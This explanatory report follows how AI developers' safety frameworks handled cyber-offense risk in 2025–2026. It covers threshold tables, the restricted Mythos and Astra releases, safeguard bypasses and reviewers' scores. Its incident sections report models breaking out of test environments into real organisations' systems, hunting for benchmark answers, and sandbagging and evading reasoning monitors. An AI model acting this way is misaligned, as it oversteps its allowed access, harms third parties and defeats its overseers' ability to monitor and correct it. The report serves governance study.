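OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU code. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires. The cyber levels in the two documents are very similar.

| Tier in the governance framework | What the model can do | Closest level in the Preparedness Framework |
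|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | It gives no more help than public resources do, or gives real technical help to attacks that use known methods | None, since OpenAI dropped Low and Medium in 2025 |
| Tier 2 | It gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to cyber operations | High |
| Tier 3 | It builds zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical, in the same words |

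Tier 1 is broad. OpenAI's examples include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations", which fairly describes the 2025 extortion campaign. However, Claude automated so much of that campaign that a similar model might belong in Tier 2.

Tier 2 repeats the definition of High but adds the phrase about small organizations. On a strict reading, it would not cover a model that helped only governments. This may matter little in practice, because a model that removes a bottleneck for a government will usually help smaller groups too.

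The two documents differ more in what OpenAI has to do. Under the governance framework, OpenAI may not release a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable. It must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might change that judgment. But the governance framework assigns no particular safeguards to the cyber tiers. The Preparedness Framework is more specific. It halts development of Critical models and requires protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses High cyber models widely inside the company.

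In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by ignoring that last requirement. OpenAI has since made clear that the governance framework is the one it follows for SB 53, so a similar complaint about the Preparedness Framework would probably be harder to bring under that law.

### Cyber operations leave the RSP

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Its table of thresholds has four rows:

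- help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- help with developing new ones;
- AI systems with the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage;
- the automation of research in important fields, especially AI.

Anthropic's policy has no row for cyber offense. The company also removed the October 2024 entry that listed cyber operations for study, along with its promises to test models for these abilities and consult experts about them. On the five-step scale, cyber offense dropped from step 2, a risk the company monitors, to step 1, a risk the policy does not mention.

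That same month, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that each of its member companies had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. After Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy, this was still true of the company only because of its compliance framework.

Anthropic revised the RSP four more times by July without restoring cyber operations. The changelog for these revisions, versions 3.1 to 3.4, describes several new definitions of automated research and more power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but nothing about cyber offense. Version 3.4 was still the newest in September 2026, when Zhu counted nine versions.

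The omission also weakens other parts of the policy. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, but the report only has to cover the threats in the table. Anthropic may include cyber offense, and it must explain how it chooses which risks to assess. But the outside reviewer who checks each year whether Anthropic followed the RSP no longer has a cyber commitment to check.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are much better than its own and would cost it no more. Williams and Freund praised this promise because it could lead companies to compete on safety. But it applies only to Anthropic's "prioritized risks", so if OpenAI developed a much better way to stop hackers from misusing its models, Anthropic would probably have no duty under the RSP to try to match it.

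The table could still cover hacking indirectly at its highest threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI systems doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic recommends that developers then show that their models haven't made any user much more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would include one caused by hacking. But a model could become very dangerous when used by a hacker long before it could replace a company's whole research staff.

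### The missing explanation

Anthropic's new policy gives no reason for dropping cyber operations. In an analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, Williams and Freund guess that the company came to see catastrophic harm from them as unlikely. They suggest the same reason for radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic removed at the same time. They also note that cyber operations had never been a formal risk category in the policy.

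Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite" and highlights the new risk reports and safety goals. It published marked-up comparisons with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, so a reader could find the deletion of cyber offense only by comparing the two versions. SB 53 presumably did not require Anthropic to justify the change, because the company's framework under that law is the separate compliance document.

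Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a detailed explanation of it. Williams and Freund report reasons from him and from Anthropic that concern the policy's general design. These include the drawbacks of pausing alone and the temptation not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky also argues that the strongest security against theft by states is not yet possible.

These are reasons not to adopt a cyber rule that could force Anthropic to pause, but they do not explain why it left cyber offense out of the new table, since most rows contain no such rule. For sabotage, for example, Anthropic promises only to report on its models' abilities and behavior, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry.

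Anthropic could have treated cyber offense the same way. It could have used its 2024 definition of cyber operations as the threshold and promised to publish its test results and describe its safeguards. It could also have recommended that every developer make a strong argument that its models would not make catastrophic cyberattacks much more likely. This would have committed Anthropic to little beyond what it was already doing.

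The version 3.0 rewrite also removed one of the main obstacles to a cyber threshold, Anthropic's uncertainty about which safeguards to require. Anthropic no longer has to list the safeguards for future thresholds in advance, because the recommendations ask developers to argue that the risk is low and let them choose how to keep it low. So Anthropic deleted the cyber entry just when it had become easier to turn into a threshold.

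The most plausible explanation is still Williams and Freund's guess that few cyberattacks could meet the policy's narrower definition of a catastrophe. Anthropic also wrote that it wanted to focus the policy on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most", which suggests that cyber offense had a lower priority. Anthropic did not seem to think it harmless, since it introduced new detectors for cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month.

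### What Anthropic asked governments to do

Four months after the rewrite, Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal addressed mainly to the US federal government. Anthropic (2026) names four risks that large developers should have to address: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. It chose them because it thought frontier models could soon contribute to each, and because the harm could be severe and hard to undo.

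Under the proposal, a developer would have to test its models for each of these risks and publish a summary of the results. Its safety framework would have to explain how it evaluates each risk and which safeguards it applies. At least every six months, the developer would also publish a report on the remaining danger in each category, which an independent evaluator would review. Each year, the developer would certify that it had followed its framework.

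Anthropic also wanted governments to be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models, though it offered several options without insisting on one. Under one option, a government agency could act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe in any of the four categories. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The agency could therefore stop a release because of a finding about cyber offense alone, which no version of the RSP had clearly required Anthropic to do.

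The proposal also includes measures to help society withstand cyberattacks. Anthropic asked for enough funding for public agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws and process them in less than seven days. This would address part of the delay between finding and fixing flaws, which Anthropic had seen in its own backlog. Another measure is a reserve of control equipment that power and water companies could use to replace devices disabled in an attack.

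Anthropic had changed its position on regulation. In 2025, it proposed a federal transparency law that named CBRN weapons and misaligned AI systems but not cyber offense. The table shows how the company treated cyber offense in its policy documents over the following year.

| Date | Document | Treatment of cyber offense |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Proposal for a federal transparency law | Not among the named risks |
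| December 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework | Covered, with tiers |
| February 2026 | RSP version 3.0 | Removed |
| March 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework, version 1.1 | Tiers revised |
| June 2026 | Advanced AI Framework | One of four risks that governments should regulate |
| July 2026 | RSP version 3.4 | Still absent |

### Inconsistency or different purposes

Anthropic's position can be read as contradictory. It told governments that cyber offense was among the most serious near-term risks from AI, but did not name it in the policy meant to cover the catastrophic risks it considers most important. The other three risks in the June proposal all appear in the RSP's table. Anthropic also wanted the law to require regular public reports on cyber risk, while its own policy required regular reports that could leave cyber risk out. It clearly took the danger seriously, since by then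 it had limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability.

The other reading is that the documents have different purposes. The June proposal follows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a much lower bar than the RSP. A cyberattack could easily meet the law's definition without threatening the stability of the world. Anthropic also stated in the RSP that the policy was not meant to be comprehensive and that separate documents would deal with legal requirements. OpenAI likewise defines catastrophe differently in its two frameworks, but it covers cyber offense in both.

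There is also a practical argument for this reading. Attackers can switch to another company's model or an open one, so a rule binding every large developer would do more good than a promise by Anthropic alone. A company can reasonably ask for such a law without first adopting the rule itself.

The second reading explains why the RSP contains no strict cyber rule, but it doesn't fully explain why the RSP omits cyber offense altogether. One column of the RSP's table lists recommendations that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should follow but does not promise to follow alone. The company says these recommendations guide its public policy work. If Anthropic believed that only collective action could deal with cyber offense, that column was the natural place to say so. Anthropic could have added a cyber row in July 2026, a month after its proposal to governments. Version 3.4 made five changes,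 including a new rule on disclosing redactions, but none concerned cyber offense.

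## Restricted releases and the first Critical rating in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to offer to the public. Anthropic's RSP no longer mentioned cyber offense, so the company limited the release by choice. OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra that summer, but its framework had a rule for it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, the day the new RSP took effect. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's systems, a precaution it had never taken before.

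Over the next few weeks, the model found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

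Mythos Preview stood out most at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts on flaws in Firefox, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably in a formal version of the same task. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did much better than Opus 4.6 when Anthropic removed those two. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, so a developer that relied on CyberGym alone could have underestimated the improvement in writing exploits.

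On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that would use it for defense. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It monitored for misuse but did not block requests, because it had vetted the partners and wanted them to have the model's full abilities.

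Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and feared that some would release them without safeguards. It wanted important software fixed before then. In May, it added that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model.

By 22 May, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Anthropic was also scanning over 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows what had happened to the high- and critical-severity flaws in those projects.

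| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had checked it | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was real and the reviewers agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the reported flaws to maintainers without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, but maintainers had patched only one in seven of the reported flaws. Most of the reports were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before disclosure, although Anthropic acknowledged that the low number of patches also reflected an overloaded system.

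Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### No written threshold required the limit

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it assessed risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It reported the cyber results in a separate chapter.

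Anthropic therefore considered the model too dangerous to sell widely while rating its catastrophic risk as low. These judgments are consistent, because the RSP, the company's main safety policy, sets a very high bar for what counts as a catastrophe. As a result, however, the policy did not influence Anthropic's most important release decision of the spring.

Anthropic's legal compliance framework sets a much lower threshold. According to the same system card, it covers harms such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in financial damage. NotPetya caused about ten times that much financial damage. Anthropic attributed the limit to its test results and did not cite this framework as a reason either.

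Because Anthropic had no written rule, it also had no stated test for ending the restriction. On 2 June, it said it still needed "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later, it released a model of the same class to the public. The safeguards may well have passed their last tests that week, but outsiders had no standard for judging whether they were ready.

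### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was released for general use with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5's classifiers pass flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

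Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department.

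The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if every model had to meet this standard, developers could hardly release new ones. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process.

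According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

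The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The order was far more binding than anything in Anthropic's own policy, because the company had to obey it despite disagreeing. But the government published no capability threshold or safeguard standard, so other developers could not learn from the episode what would get their own models suspended.

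### Four groups of cyber use

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should block. The list sorts requests by how much they would help attackers compared with defenders.

| Group | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
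| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure programming, debugging, installing patches, analyzing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

If the owner of the online shop asked Fable 5 to repair the missing check on the invoice page, the request would be benign. A request to look for unknown flaws in the shop's code would usually be low-risk dual use, which the classifiers might allow or block. The classifiers should block a request for a program that exploits the flaw, even if the owner only wanted to test the shop.

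Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". A wide margin annoys legitimate users, but it also means that someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers may reach only harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it considered the Amazon finding a case of someone getting just inside the margin.

The list is more precise than any cyber threshold Anthropic had published, and it includes specific attacks on industrial systems. But it describes how one product should behave, and Anthropic can change the categories without amending its safety policy. It also sets no capability level at which a model needs these classifiers.

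### A draft scale for bypasses

Anthropic also proposed a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers would score four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn the bypass into a real attack;
- how easily attackers could discover or obtain it.

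The total gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

Anthropic illustrates that last rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that made a model reveal the flaw then would have been serious, but the same bypass would now rate CJS-0 because any security scanner can find the flaw.

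By this standard, the Amazon finding would probably have been CJS-0 too, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right. Anthropic drafted the scale during and just after the dispute, so it had an obvious interest in that result. Still, a shared scale would have made the dispute between the company and the government more specific.

The first score has the same weakness as thresholds that measure uplift against competitors' models. If another company released an equally capable model without safeguards, every bypass of Fable 5 would look less serious, even as attacks increased. The scale rates only bypasses, so a developer could adopt it without setting any threshold for the model itself.

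### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and it called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release. The model was taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that each required attacking a piece of software to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Copies of the model that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and looked for the answers. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

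By then, most of the copies had already worked out the right answer from public code. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed OpenAI would also check how they had found the answer. Some copies objected and refused to take part.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand how serious the problem was. OpenAI had also not used its monitor for models' written reasoning in these tests. It later found that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

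OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, built more isolated test environments and began training models to stop when a task is impossible.

### Anthropic revises its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected to the internet.

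Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or other production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying the models had believed everything was simulated. On 9 September, it withdrew much of that explanation. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the target was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic admitted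 that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It occurred in January 2026, a month before Anthropic removed cyber operations from the RSP, but the company did not discover it until August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this behavior. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed it in Mythos 5, because it also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

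Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes that followed. The company paused cyber tests of unreleased models and some training, and restarted most of this work after adding a classifier that stops escape attempts. It asked outside testers to seal their test networks, tell models exactly which systems they may attack, and watch each run live. It also gave METR broad access to investigate.

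AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

No criminal was using the model in any of these cases. Most cyber thresholds cover only the help a model gives to attackers, so a developer could comply with one and still test a model in a poorly isolated environment. OpenAI's framework also required protection against misaligned models with High cyber ability, but OpenAI had argued in February that this requirement did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

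### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, its next major model, based on tests from the previous few days. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring all of the model's tool use, including during training.

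OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have reflected flaws it had seen in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8 that had become public more recently. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

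OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. The model built a browser attack that could run commands on a computer when someone opened a web file. It also combined several previously unknown flaws in the operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

This is strong evidence that Astra could attack well-defended software, but it does not clearly meet the full definition of Critical. One of the two ways to reach that rating requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover far fewer. OpenAI deserves credit for not using that gap to argue for a High rating, after reading an unclear passage of the same framework in its own favor in February.

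### Release in stages

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. The public version can review code and write patches but refuses to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI gave the stronger cyber functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

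OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs the classifiers and account checks it has behind the model's refusals.

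OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behavior seen at Hugging Face. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures in such tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models may detect that they are being tested.

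The most troubling result, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges, is that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating thoughts there. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out simulated sabotage. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests that included such instructions, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall. But OpenAI's case for releasing a Critical model relied partly on monitors that read this reasoning. Six days later, Anthropic published its own example of a misled monitor.

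### How far the Critical rule constrained OpenAI

The table compares OpenAI's two sets of rules with what the company did.

| Stage | 2023 rule | 2025 rule | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical looks likely | Stop training until safeguards can keep the rating at High or below | Add safeguards | Paused internal work that fell short of the new controls |
| The model is Critical | No further development, except for safety work, if it is still Critical after safeguards | Stop development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Confirmed the rating four days after restarting a large training run for future versions of Astra |
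| Release | Only if the rating is Medium or below after safeguards | Only if the safeguards reduce the risk enough | Judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model |

The rule had some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, held back its largest training run until 28 August, and added monitoring that it said used a lot of computing power. However, the two-week training pause began because of the Hugging Face incident, so the prospect of a Critical rating explains only part of the delay. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls.

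OpenAI can reasonably argue that it complied. The 2025 rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had new controls in place before it confirmed the rating. In its September notice, OpenAI said the safeguards had to prevent attackers from using Astra for serious attacks and catch dangerous actions by the model itself. But OpenAI had not written a standard for Critical safeguards when it adopted the rule. It decided what would be sufficient while preparing to release the model, and it also chose when to confirm the rating. A company that controls both can wait to confirm a rating until it has met its own standard, so the rule never requires it to stop.

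The 2023 rule would have been harder to satisfy during development. On 7 August, OpenAI had strong reason to forecast a Critical rating, and if its leaders had accepted that forecast, the rule would have stopped training until safeguards could lower the rating to High. The 2023 rule for release might not have blocked the public version of Astra, since a model that refuses to write exploits could have scored Medium or below with its safeguards on. The version for testers would have been a harder case, although OpenAI suggested in 2023 that limiting a model to trusted users might lower its rating.

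OpenAI had good reason to stop repeating its capability tests with safeguards on, but it could have kept the stricter halt on development without those tests. For example, it could have required an outside evaluator to confirm that the safeguards were adequate before development resumed.

### The position in December 2026

GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both succeeded on AISI's hardest cyber range. This supports OpenAI's judgment of Astra's abilities, and AISI considered it consistent with a Critical rating for both models. AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards, so the results are not evidence that the safeguards on the public versions were sufficient.

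Anthropic still keeps its strongest cyber models from the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model of that name as available to vetted organizations through the company's verification programs. In October, Anthropic had reorganized this access into three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into one called Specialized Access. Security teams apply for the tier that fits their work. The tiers determine which users may use advanced cyber abilities, but the RSP still does not specify which models need such limits.

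## How outside reviewers judged the treatment of cyber risk

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored highest in two of the best-known reviews, by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, although it has never set a specific threshold for cyber offense. Both reviews rate a framework across all the risks it covers and give no separate score for cyber offense, so the reviewers' opinions of each company's cyber rules appear only in individual criteria and comments.

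### An early call for a separate cyber threshold

In March 2024, Anthropic still used one general definition of dangerous misuse. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's first policy with the British government's guidance on capability scaling. They judged, without giving scores, how well Anthropic followed each part of the guidance that they considered essential.

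They praised Anthropic's commitment to pause but found its misuse thresholds so vague that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed them. A "significant" increase in cyber misuse could look very different from one in biological misuse, they argued, and would almost certainly need different safeguards. They wanted companies to set a separate threshold for each kind of misuse.

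They also wanted each threshold to state an absolute level of risk. In other industries, the maximum accepted chance of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested a figure in this range for ASL-4 and one a hundred times lower for ASL-3. Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4 instead compared the risk from AI with the risk from other sources, and the risk from those sources can change. A wave of ordinary ransomware, for example, could make a model's share of the risk look smaller even if the model helped just as many attackers.

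A limit based on deaths suits cyber offense less well than biology because it would have missed a costly attack such as NotPetya. SaferAI later suggested that companies could express the risk they accept as economic damage for cyber offense and as deaths for biological and chemical weapons.

The think tank's researchers did not expect a complete set of thresholds at once. In their view, a company could set a date for publishing its assessment of the most dangerous fields and list others for further study. Anthropic's October 2024 policy looked much like this, but it listed cyber operations for further study. The researchers had used cyber misuse as an example of a risk that needed its own threshold.

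SaferAI's reviewer called Anthropic's October 2024 policy weaker and vaguer than the one it replaced. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a later study by SaferAI's staff, reports that Anthropic had dropped two parts of its first policy, a numerical safety buffer and a plan for pausing. The criticism is only partly right for cyber offense, because the 2023 policy had no measurable cyber threshold. But when Anthropic turned its autonomy threshold into a checkpoint for review, it removed the only numerical test that could have triggered safeguards because of a model's hacking skills.

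### What the main reviews measure

Earlier academic papers had proposed criteria for grading frameworks without applying them. SaferAI's staff scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The total gives equal weight to how a company identifies risks, decides when a risk is too high, reduces it, and assigns responsibility. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%.

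The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies from A to F for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index has 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. For that area, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but left the grading to the experts. The index and SaferAI's review are therefore not fully independent, so their agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI lead is weaker evidence than it looks.

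| Developer | SaferAI's overall score | Future of Life Institute grade for frameworks, July 2026 | Cyber provision in the version SaferAI scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | Further study, with no threshold |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | High and Critical levels |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | A model that "could facilitate cybersecurity threats" |
| Meta | 21% | C- | High and Critical levels, based on three harmful outcomes |
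| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | One Critical Capability Level |
| xAI | 16% | D | Refusal of harmful requests, with no numerical cyber threshold |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded | Several examples, including a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days |

SaferAI's scores do not track the strength of a framework's cyber provisions. Magic's cyber wording, which METR quotes in its comparison of frameworks, is among the most concrete. One of its examples is a model that would give a malicious person with a talented computer science student's skills a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure, given three months and $1 million of computing. Magic still scored 11%, because most of SaferAI's criteria concern other matters, such as governance and safeguards.

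By the time the institute's experts graded Anthropic, the company had removed cyber operations from its policy, but it still got the highest grade for its framework. Its separate compliance framework, which has cyber tiers, may have helped. Because the experts gave one grade covering all risks, readers can't tell how much the removal lowered Anthropic's grade, if at all.

The experts noted that no company had run trials with human participants on the flagship models in the index, even though many cyber thresholds depend on how much a model helps people. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". That timing matters for cyber risk because OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards before the company makes wide internal use of a model with High cyber capability.

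METR records which frameworks contain each of nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but does not score the frameworks. In the text, it identifies Anthropic as the only company that was leaving cyber offense for further investigation. But its summary table lists cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic covers, just as it lists cybersecurity for OpenAI. The table therefore does not distinguish between studying a risk and having to act on it.

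Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, also covers companies' safety research and the documents they publish with their models. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the scorecard in September 2025, before any model had received a High cyber rating.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, citing AI Lab Watch, reports that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published the following month, omitted those thresholds.

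### How one score arises

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has described, for every risk, a warning sign that it can test for before release. SaferAI gave OpenAI 50% ("moderately addressed") and Google DeepMind 25% ("partially addressed"). Each score covers all of a company's risks, but applying the criterion to the two companies' cyber provisions shows how such a difference can arise.

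| What the criterion asks for | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A warning sign that the company can test for | The model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | The model gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause extra harm "at severe scale" |
| Enough precision to give a clear signal | Partly: testers could set these tasks, but would have to decide what "reasonably hardened" means | Very little: Google gives no amount for either the uplift or the harm |
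| A close link to the company's tests | Weak: the definition has no pass mark | Weak: the definition has no pass mark |

SaferAI attributed the gap mainly to OpenAI having two levels with different responses, while Google DeepMind had only one for most risks. It also listed the merger of Google DeepMind's two cyber levels among the changes that lowered the company's score on the criterion.

An alert does not block a release, so SaferAI had some reason not to count Google's alert threshold as a second, earlier level, though Google could argue that it is one.

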